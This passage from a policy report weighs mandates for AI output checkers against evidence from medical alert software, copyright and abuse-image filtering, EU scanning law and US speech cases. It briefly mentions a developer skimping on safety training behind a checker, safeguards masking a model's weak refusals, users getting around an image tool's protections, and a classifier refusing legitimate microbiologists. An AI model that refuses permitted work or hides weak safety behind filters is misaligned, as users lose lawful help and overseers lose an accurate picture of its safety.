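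A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms, taken at 90 centres between 1998 and 2006, found a smaller effect. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% after centres adopted the software, and the miss rate didn't change.

These studies included old film mammograms and radiologists who were new to the software, so their results might not apply to experienced users reading digital images. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, using the software for about four fifths of the images. They linked the mammograms to cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year or before their next screening. Radiologists missed 14.7% of cancers with the software and 12.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With or without the software, the false-positive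 rate was about 8.5% and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the findings.

The radiologists may also have shown automation bias. The 107 who worked both with and without the software missed 16.7% of cancers with it and 10.4% without it. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if the software had not marked them. But they advise caution about their own result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only about 12% of their mammograms without the software, and they may have used it more often for difficult images.

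Alert fatigue could also explain why the software added so little. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate of its accuracy, the software would find one additional cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to dismiss thousands of marks and still act on the right one. We can't tell from the studies whether radiologists failed to find more cancers because they ignored correct marks, because they trusted the software too much in areas it left unmarked, or because it rarely marked a cancer they would have missed.

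### Why newer software did better in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, the areas the software had marked.

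The table compares the results with those of Lehman and colleagues. The Swedish detection rates come from an earlier report on the same trial, as cited in the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | US, without software | US, with software | Sweden, without AI | Sweden, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12.7% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| False-positive rate | 8.6% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
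| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The Swedish miss rates look worse than the American ones partly because the Swedish researchers followed the women for longer, up to two years after screening, so more missed cancers had time to appear. The useful comparison is between the two columns for each country. In Sweden, the AI procedure found more cancers without increasing false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

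The number of cancers that appeared between screenings is a stricter test than the number found at screening, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be chance. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI procedure wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure. It succeeded narrowly, since the confidence interval extends to 18% worse. So the trial provides good evidence that radiologists can safely do less reading with this software, and weaker evidence that the software improves women's health.

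The Swedish software was about two decades newer than the product the FDA approved in 1998, and radiologists used it differently. The American software marked mammograms regardless of risk, while the Swedish radiologists saw marks only where the risk was relatively high, which spared them many false alarms. The risk score also directed the second radiologist to the women most likely to have cancer.

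The trial was also more reliable. Random assignment means radiologists could not have saved the software for difficult cases. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is a higher standard to beat than one. The trial measured the radiologists and the AI together, so its results already include any harm from automation bias, in which radiologists trust the score too much, and the benefits outweighed any such harm.

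A study from South Korea suggests AI can help even without the Swedish workflow. A single radiologist read each mammogram with AI support, much as in the United States. The same review reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. But the study didn't assign women at random, so its evidence is less certain than Sweden's.

A law requiring mammography software in 2005 would have entrenched a technology that later evidence showed to be useless, and it might have discouraged the switch to something better. The requirement would have looked reasonable to legislators at the time, because the FDA had approved the software, Medicare paid for it and clinics were buying it quickly.

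### Prescription alerts that doctors dismiss

American rules on electronic health records came closer to a real mandate. From 2011, the federal government paid doctors and hospitals to use these records if they met several conditions, including switching on automatic checks for drug interactions and allergies. It later cut Medicare payments to providers who didn't meet the conditions. The requirement for automatic checks was a typical design mandate, because it required the checks to be on but set no limit on false alarms and no target for preventing harm.

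Doctors override most drug-allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, examined 101,492 alerts from 2023 and found that prescribers had overridden 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. The alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, about 11 each, and the most common reactions were itching, rashes and nausea. Repeated warnings about reactions like itching leave doctors poorly prepared for a warning about a fatal one.

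Override rates for drug interaction alerts are slightly lower. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in a year. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* links high override rates to alerts of little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. It also notes that health professionals generally prefer alerts to tools that make them look up interactions themselves.

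An override isn't always a mistake. In the Saudi hospital, doctors most often explained an override by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they meant it, they followed the alert's advice in most overrides. But some may have picked a reason just to close the window quickly.

Override rates also don't measure harm to patients. In the allergy study, prescribers accepted 1,074 alerts, and a few may have prevented a serious reaction. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that prescription alerts can reduce harm to patients. A regulator would need to know how much harm the alerts prevent and whether fewer, better alerts would prevent more, but a rule that only requires the checks to be on doesn't produce that information.

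Unlike these doctors, the students in Lyell's experiment overrode only 8% of correct alerts and obeyed most of the false ones. They were less experienced, but they also saw few alerts, and every correct one concerned a serious error. This suggests that automation bias and alert fatigue are partly alternatives, since people learn to ignore a check with low precision and rely on one with high precision. If so, improving a checker's precision would reduce alert fatigue but might increase automation bias.

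### Do firms cut other safeguards?

A company that has to pass a particular test has a reason to concentrate its safety budget on that test, especially if passing also protects it from lawsuits, as FDA approval does for some devices. But the medical studies don't show manufacturers or clinics cutting other safeguards after passing a test. The history of mammography software shows only that clinics will buy a check of unproven value if they are reimbursed for it.

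The Swedish trial replaced one safeguard with another, using AI instead of a second radiologist for most women. But the trial was designed to test that replacement, and the researchers counted the cancers that screening missed. Removing a safeguard unannounced would be more dangerous because nobody would be measuring the effects.

An AI developer could make such a cut by putting less effort into safety training because its checker catches most of the resulting failures. Outsiders would find this hard to notice. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the full safeguards hid an early version's weak refusals, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had deliberately neglected the training. China's test of raw model output would make this kind of cut difficult.

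### How device law treats software

US law treats software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators infer that intent largely from what the manufacturer says about the product. A program that counts steps for general fitness is usually exempt, while one that uses the same data to detect a heart condition probably isn't.

The FDA places devices in three classes by risk. Most class I devices, the least risky, need no review before sale. For class II, the manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III, the riskiest, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The first mammography software went through this strictest review, but the results were still disappointing because the review relied on tests with selected images, and good performance on those didn't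 carry over to ordinary clinics.

Medical device manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. They identify how a device could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide which risks are unacceptable. To reduce a risk, they first consider a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. They then have to verify that the measure works and hasn't introduced a new risk.

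A checker would normally count as a protective measure, because it leaves the main model unchanged. A manufacturer that followed the standard would therefore first ask whether it could make the model itself safer. It would also have to consider whether the checker creates new risks, such as automation bias and wrongly blocked information. None of the current AI laws clearly demands this much of a company that adds a filter.

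Software changes more often than most devices. A significant change ordinarily needs a new FDA review, but since 2022 the law has allowed manufacturers to get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each new version and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, though changes outside the plan may still need a new review.

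Once a device is on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers describe their training and test data, examine performance across patient groups, and plan how to detect a decline in performance after sale. Such a decline is a particular concern with AI because hospitals may use the software with patients or equipment that differ from those in its training data.

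Much medical software is exempt from all this. In 2016 Congress created an exemption for certain software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets it. The software must meet four criteria. It may not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so mammography software doesn't qualify. It must also let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (statute quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

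According to *Clinical decision support* (2026), a Docnotes blog post on the guidance, drug-interaction checks can qualify for the exemption, but software that detects a stroke or sepsis from real-time data remains a device. The federal government could therefore push hospitals to switch on a check even if no federal agency had tested its accuracy. A mandate for AI checkers could easily have the same gap if one authority required them but none had to test them.

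The exemption also depends on the assumption that being able to review a recommendation protects people against overreliance, which the experiments call into question. The students in Lyell's experiment could review the software's recommendations and were explicitly told to do so, but in most cases they still missed the errors that the software had missed.

Lawyers differ on how much the FDA still worries about automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that the 2026 guidance no longer discusses automation bias and time pressure as factors in deciding whether software merely supports a professional. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* points out that the guidance still warns of automation bias and that the FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions. Both can be right if the FDA has moved the concern from one criterion to another. Either way, more software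 now seems likely to reach doctors without a review.

### What a chatbot checker could borrow

Whether device law covers a product depends on its intended use, and a general chatbot has no specific one. The same model may help someone with a tax form and then explain their blood test. If its developer makes no medical claims, the chatbot will probably fall outside device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. By contrast, CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory", because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

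Lawmakers could get around this by defining an intended use for the checker instead of the chatbot. For example, a classifier might be intended to detect suicidal thoughts in English-language messages from teenagers. That use is specific enough to test, and the likely harm from a miss is clear enough to assign a risk class. A classifier for rude language could go in the lowest class and one for biological weapons in the highest. The approach works less well for a checker meant to stop "harmful content" in general, since nobody can assemble a representative test for that.

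The order of risk controls would carry over to AI without much difficulty. Before relying on a checker, a developer would have to explain why it couldn't make the model itself safer, and why it needed a checker rather than a warning. Unlike a fixed rule that requires a filter, this would leave the developer free to choose a better method when one appears.

Tests before release would have to include the people who will work with the checker. When a checker automatically blocks an answer, the user can't override it, so the alert fatigue seen in hospitals doesn't arise in the same form. But some AI agents ask the user to approve an action. If they ask too often about harmless actions, users may start approving everything, as doctors do with allergy alerts. A company could measure this by inserting test requests that a careful user should reject but that do no harm if approved, and counting how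 many users approve them.

Users of an ordinary chatbot might also trust its answers more if they know a checker has read them. This would be a mistake if the checker looks only for dangerous content, not factual errors. Whether people make this mistake is an open question, but a company could find out cheaply with a controlled test. It could show a notice about the checker to a random half of its users and compare how often each half acts on a wrong answer.

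Approval for planned changes suits checkers because developers retrain them frequently. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block less, a regulator with such a plan could have required the new version to pass a fixed set of tests for both misses and false positives. But the plan would have to let developers fix a checker without waiting for the regulator when attackers find a way around it. The main model may also change, so a test result for one combination of model and checker wouldn't necessarily apply to the next.

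Monitoring after release would be the hardest part to copy. A missed breast cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and American cancer registries record it, which is how Lehman and colleagues could count the cancers that radiologists had missed among hundreds of thousands of women. No registry links a chatbot's answers to what users did next. If a checker lets through bad advice about a drug and the user falls ill, the hospital may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and the company may never hear about the illness. Mandatory incident reports would show some of these cases, but they wouldn't provide a miss rate, because nobody would know how many went unreported.

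## What did filtering mandates do to lawful speech online?

Governments have pushed online platforms for more than a decade to filter what users share, mainly to stop copyright infringement and child sexual abuse. The filters work well on files already identified as unlawful. They are less reliable on new material, and almost everything a generative AI model produces is new. The EU's highest court accepts a filtering duty only if the filter adequately separates lawful from unlawful content, a test that would be hard for many AI checkers to pass. American courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech.

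We have little evidence of how much lawful speech filtering mandates blocked. YouTube uploaders dispute about one copyright claim in 200 and win most of those disputes. However, YouTube introduced its filter in 2007, long before the EU adopted a filtering duty, so we can learn from its figures how often a large filter errs, but very little about what the law changed.

### Europe's ban on general monitoring

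Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The rule dates from a 2000 directive. Three rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) define what it forbids.

In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Belgian royalty society SABAM asked a court to order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law prohibited such an order. The filter would have burdened the company, processed every customer's personal data and might have blocked lawful files, partly because copyright exceptions differ between member states. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court reached the same result for a social network.

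After an Austrian politician won a case over an insulting post, however, the CJEU said in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) that a court could order Facebook to remove copies of the post and others with an equivalent message. The order has to specify what to look for, so that Facebook can use automated search tools and doesn't have to assess each post itself. A platform may therefore have to search all posts for specific content that a court has already judged unlawful.

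A court could similarly order a chatbot's developer to stop it repeating a particular false accusation. This order would be harder to comply with, because a chatbot words the accusation differently each time. A crude filter also blocks too much. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT cut off any answer containing certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because the chatbot falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter blocked the false statement, but it also blocked every true statement that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

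Article 8 probably doesn't protect chatbots, because it covers services that carry or store information provided by their users, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. The EU could therefore require a check on every AI output without breaching Article 8, but the fundamental rights behind the three rulings would still apply.

### How Article 17 made room for filters

In 2019, the EU made large upload platforms such as YouTube answerable for their users' copyright infringements. Article 17 of the copyright directive starts from the idea that a platform which gives the public access to uploaded works is using those works itself and needs the rights holders' permission. Without permission, the platform is liable unless it can show that it

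- made its best efforts to get permission,
- made its best efforts to keep out specific works for which the rights holders had supplied the necessary information, and
- removed infringing copies promptly after a notice and made its best efforts to stop them from reappearing.

The article gives lighter duties to young platforms with a small turnover. Platforms must not prevent lawful uploads, including quotations, reviews and parodies. The article does not allow a general monitoring obligation, and it requires platforms to give users a complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision to block.

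A platform that receives millions of uploads can hardly comply with Article 17 without a filter, although the article doesn't use the word. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the parts that lead to filtering. According to the judgment (IPPT, *CJEU*), Poland objected that algorithms would decide what was unlawful before anyone had seen it, and so would block lawful content.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed with much of this but still upheld the article. It accepted that platforms have to review uploads in advance and that this limits freedom of expression. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) points out that the Court also noted that there seemed to be no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools at the time. Kornelius, in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*, likewise describes the duty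 as a de facto requirement to filter that could lead to over-blocking.

The Court upheld Article 17 because of its protections for users. Drawing on its earlier rulings, it held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Under the ruling, platforms need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, but they must succeed in leaving lawful uploads available, so an upload should stay up when a filter can't determine whether it is lawful.

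### Would an AI checker pass the same test?

Article 17 doesn't cover chatbots, but the Court based its test on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which limits any filtering duty that EU law might create. The test would not stop a company from choosing to filter its own chatbot.

The Court never said how many errors are too many, and the answer for AI depends heavily on which error rate a judge looks at. Anthropic's weapons checker refuses only about one real query in 2,000, which sounds adequate. But forbidden queries are so rare that most of its refusals are probably mistakes, and by that measure it sounds hopeless. The Court was concerned about the blocking of lawful content, so the share of real queries refused seems the more natural measure, though a judge might reasonably also want to know the share of refusals that are mistaken.

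The rule that providers must not be required to make an independent assessment is a bigger obstacle. A checker can compare an answer with a list of song lyrics and block a near-complete copy, but it can't determine whether a damaging statement about a politician is false without facts that are in neither the prompt nor the output. By this reasoning, a filtering duty for defamation would fail unless a court had first specified the statement. A duty for intimate images has the same weakness unless providers can rely on proof of consent, which some of them should collect under the recital to the EU's nudification ban.

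Weapons instructions and self-harm content raise a different problem, because checkers enforce company policies, not the law. A student who asks how botulinum toxin works is doing nothing illegal in any EU country, and the microbiologists whom Fable 5 refused at launch usually weren't either. A legislature that wanted to compel refusals in these areas would have to define unlawful output narrowly enough to exclude these questions, and today's classifiers would then probably block too much.

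A law requiring checker models could easily copy the complaint procedure, but it would be less useful for AI outputs. A video that YouTube wrongly blocks is usually still worth publishing three days later, while someone whose question about a drug interaction set off a filter needs the answer right away.

### How often copyright claims are wrong

YouTube's filter, Content ID, compares each upload with reference files that rights holders supplied. If it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, take its advertising revenue or track how many people watch it. In most cases, the rights holder leaves the video up and takes the revenue.

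The table's 2021 counts come from Tubefilter (2021). For 2024, TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives mainly rates, so the last three figures are estimates based on them.

| | First half of 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims | 722.6 million | over 2.2 billion |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 3.7 million (0.5%) | about 12 million (0.5%) |
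| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 2.2 million (60%) | about 7.7 million (65%) |
| Share of all claims reversed | 0.31% | about 0.35% |

More than 99.6% of all claims were valid if every undisputed claim was, but most of the billions of claims were invalid if undisputed claims were invalid as often as disputed ones. The true share of valid claims must be much closer to the first figure, since people are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case, but we can't calculate how close from the data.

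EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the low dispute rate doesn't show that users are content, because YouTube has no real competitor and angry users can't show it by leaving. But not every reversal shows that the filter was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the rights holder doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days, so some uploaders win only because the rights holder didn't reply.

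Uploaders who appealed after a rights holder had rejected their dispute did better still, winning 75% of the time in 2025, according to a TorrentFreak article reposted on chat.macaw.me. YouTube also judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form, which bypasses Content ID, were likely false claims of ownership.

Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims made in 2024, compared with 0.54% of automated ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in judging whether a use is lawful, rather than in detecting matches. A critic's clip from a film, for example, matches the film perfectly but may still be a lawful quotation. The figures don't prove that the software is more accurate, because rights holders probably make manual claims in the harder cases.

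These figures also omit the number of lawful videos that Content ID scanned, which is needed to calculate a false-positive rate. The Digital Services Act is meant to fill such gaps by requiring platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. But the Act doesn't define how to measure either, and a platform that reports the share of its removals reversed on appeal, like YouTube, doesn't learn whether the removals that nobody appealed were mistaken. A law that required AI checkers' "accuracy" to be reported without defining how to measure it would also produce figures that can't be compared.

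### Known files and new ones

The usual tool against child sexual abuse material is hash matching. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already reviewed and found illegal, so the software does not have to determine whether an image is illegal. The best-known system, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is designed to recognise a picture even after resizing, and the usual estimate of its false-match rate is about one in 50 billion.

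A classifier for new images has to determine for itself whether a picture shows abuse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for a picture before a video appointment. No hash database would have contained the photo, but Google's software flagged it as abuse and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

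Police statistics give some idea of how often reports reveal no crime. Most reports from American platforms reach foreign police through a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 of these reports in 2024, and 48% concerned nothing criminal under German law. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020. They confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

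These figures measure something close to precision, because the denominator is reports rather than scanned messages. They do not give a classifier's error rate, because a report may also come from a hash match or another user, and a picture can be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. They do show that people have to examine a very large number of reports about innocent conduct, even in the area where detection works best.

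British regulators distinguish between known and new content in much the same way. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, recommended in its May *Statement* (2026) that platforms use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. On 16 November it added rules that will require pornography sites to use hash matching against child abuse material, as well as rules for terrorist content on other platforms. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, which helped shape the rules, as calling hash matching "tried and trusted".

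The November rules go beyond matching by requiring large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse material, though only in content users share publicly (Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom also dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud. After a consultation that began in June 2025, it said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It will consult on other harms next year. If Parliament approves the rules, they take effect in February 2027.

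Ofcom can also order a particular company to use accredited software, even on private messages, but the software must first meet accuracy standards set by the government. Those standards came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool, so no company has had to install one yet. This is one of the few cases in which a legislature required proof of accuracy before imposing a duty to use the software.

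Hash matching can do little for AI outputs. It can recognise a known abuse image that someone uploads for editing, and a similar technique can recognise text that a model has memorised. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an optional filter that suppresses suggestions matching public code. But newly generated images and new answers about nerve agents are not in any database. A mandate for AI checkers would therefore rely mostly on judging new content, and after more than a year of work Ofcom was confident in that kind of judgment for only one category of image.

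An AI company has an advantage over a social network because it sees the prompt as well as the result. A request to undress the person in a photo reveals much more than the resulting picture does. This should make new content easier to judge when a model generates it than when someone later posts it, though seeing the prompt doesn't help if the user hides their purpose.

### Scanning private conversations

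In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control, that would have extended scanning to encrypted messages. More than four years later, the EU still doesn't require such scanning. Instead, a temporary law lets messaging services scan voluntarily, as Euronews reports in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). That law, Regulation 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators have provisionally excluded these messages from the permanent rules too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

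The governments disagree about how far voluntary scanning should go. A German diplomatic cable lists at least nine member states that want to let services look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sex. Others want to leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images (cable summarised in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the longer Chinese edition of the same article). The European Parliament wants to limit scanning to particular users and require a judge's permission, which the Council and the Commission oppose (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

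New content has also been the hardest issue in the European Parliament. In March 2026, members rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to a post by Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the plan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog entry with later updates, quotes the post.

Supporters of wider scanning can point to real cases. Spain's representative told the other governments that a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission complained that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching throughout the EU. Opponents object that scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter urging the EU to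 abandon indiscriminate scanning. A German civil rights group complains that even the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning did not clearly answer whether scanning on this scale is proportionate.

The privacy objection applies only partly to chatbots, because a company that runs one already processes every message in order to reply. If a checker reads the same text, blocks an output and keeps no record, the user loses little privacy. The user loses more if the company stores flagged conversations, shows them to employees or reports them to the police. At the precision in the earlier example of a billion outputs, nearly every conversation a reviewer opened would contain nothing forbidden. Many people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so reading these conversations could be a more serious intrusion than a stranger looking at a wrongly flagged holiday photo.

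The original objection applies to models that run on the user's own device, because a checker there resembles client-side scanning, which inspects messages on a phone before the phone encrypts them. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it the next year after heavy criticism. A group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. China's standard for on-device AI already requires a checker and logs, which could serve as a modest safety feature or a surveillance tool, depending on who can read the logs.

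US federal law requires online services to report child abuse material they find, but expressly does not require them to search for it. If the government compelled the search, defendants could argue that the company had acted as a government agent and searched them without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. A law that forced AI companies to scan conversations for crimes and report what they found could raise the same problem. A law that only required them to block the output would be much less likely to raise it.

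### Is AI output speech in the United States?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do to speech, so a lot depends on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of an app with AI characters after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, but on 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of them (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)).

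Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case. She also ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. A company can't automatically appeal such an early decision, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the case reportedly settled, together with similar suits in several states, before the court returned to the question (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*).

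The American Enterprise Institute's *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and that, if it does, most injury claims against chatbot companies would probably fail. A defender of that protection, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warns that without it a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, or dictate their answers on any other political issue. China already has such requirements in its rules on "socialist core values".

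The next law tested in court was Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, which took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law an overbroad, content-based restriction. In September, a federal judge declined to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October, an appeals court put the law on hold while it considers the case (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it doesn't settle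 whether the images are speech.

xAI says its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, and it has sued users who allegedly got around them. Its fear is presumably that under Minnesota's law a good filter that sometimes fails is no defence, with penalties of up to $500,000. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt and has no sympathy for nudification apps or for Musk, also considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's ban on the same images at least makes allowance for adequate safeguards.

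If courts come to treat AI output as speech, a law that singles out output by its subject would normally face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail that test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Some speech has no protection, including obscenity, incitement and sexual images of real children. A law that required blocking only that speech would be easier to defend, but the filter's mistakes would still matter because they could block protected speech.

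A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block sites containing child sexual abuse material. The providers blocked them by numerical address, which many unrelated sites can share. In blocking fewer than 400 illegal sites, they also blocked more than 1.19 million innocent ones. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, partly because of this over-blocking. Modern classifiers are far more precise than address blocks, but the case shows that blocking too much lawful speech can help invalidate a filtering requirement even when its aim is legitimate.

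Companies also argue that they make editorial choices when they decide what to filter. A federal judge in Florida reaffirmed in June 2026 that the First Amendment protects content moderation (Masnick). He still sent the case to trial because the Supreme Court made it harder in 2024 to strike down a whole law before anyone has applied it. An AI company might therefore have to wait until a state enforced a filtering law against it.

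Laws that protect children do better in court. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025 under a more lenient standard, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Another judge held that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of the users' own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because a chatbot writes new sentences while a feed puts existing posts in order. A checker required only for children's accounts would still have the best prospects in an American court, provided the company could tell which accounts belong to children.

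### Does it matter that no person wrote the output?

Supporters of a mandate can reply that all of this concerns people's posts, and that a blocked AI output silences nobody. Someone whose video YouTube wrongly removes loses work and an audience, whereas no author loses anything when a checker wrongly blocks an answer, and the user can usually get that answer some other way.

The reply is right that a typical mistake does little harm, since wrongly blocking a recipe or a piece of code wastes a minute. It also explains why Article 8 doesn't fit chatbots, and why a false-positive rate that would be scandalous for a postal service might be tolerable for chatbots.

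It is less convincing as a legal argument. Freedom of expression under the EU Charter includes the freedom to receive information. Judge Conway declined to call chatbot output speech, but in the same order she recognised American users' right to receive it. AEI's case centres on this right to receive information. A reader who can't get an answer about abortion law is worse off whether a lawyer or a model would have written it.

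An AI model's output is sometimes a person's own speech, as when a man has a chatbot turn his notes into a complaint against his landlord, or a cartoonist uses an image generator to mock a president. If the checker misclassifies the complaint as harassment or the cartoon as a deepfake, it blocks that person's speech before anyone else has seen it. Poland raised the same concern about upload filters. A checker can't easily distinguish these users from someone who is only asking a question, because they all type prompts into the same box.

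The damage to lawful speech is also harder to see with AI checkers than on YouTube. A YouTube uploader knows which video disappeared, can dispute the claim, and is counted in the statistics. Someone who gets a vague refusal from an AI may not know that a filter blocked the answer, or what the answer would have contained. If a law required AI checkers without requiring companies to tell users about blocks, errors equivalent to the 2.2 million claims reversed on YouTube in half a year would go unrecorded.

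The reply mostly relies on users being free to go elsewhere. If the law forbade the same subjects on every service, users would have less of that freedom, just as they would if every company used the same checker. A toxicologist could then turn only to a library or an open-weight model on her own computer, and the people the law was meant to stop could use such a model too.

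## What did compulsory transaction monitoring achieve in banking?

American banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades, and the large ones find them with software that works much like an AI checker. The software produces millions of alerts, most of which lead nowhere. Investigators use the resulting reports mainly to add detail to cases they already have. Only about one in ten criminal investigations by the US tax authority begins with one. Fines for missed reports can also push banks to report too much. One large bank ran a monitoring system for years without connecting it to most of its transactions.

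A transaction monitor usually flags a payment after it has gone through, and the flag concerns the customer as much as the payment. Banking is therefore a better guide to laws that make AI companies report their users than to laws that make them block outputs.

### One payment from start to finish

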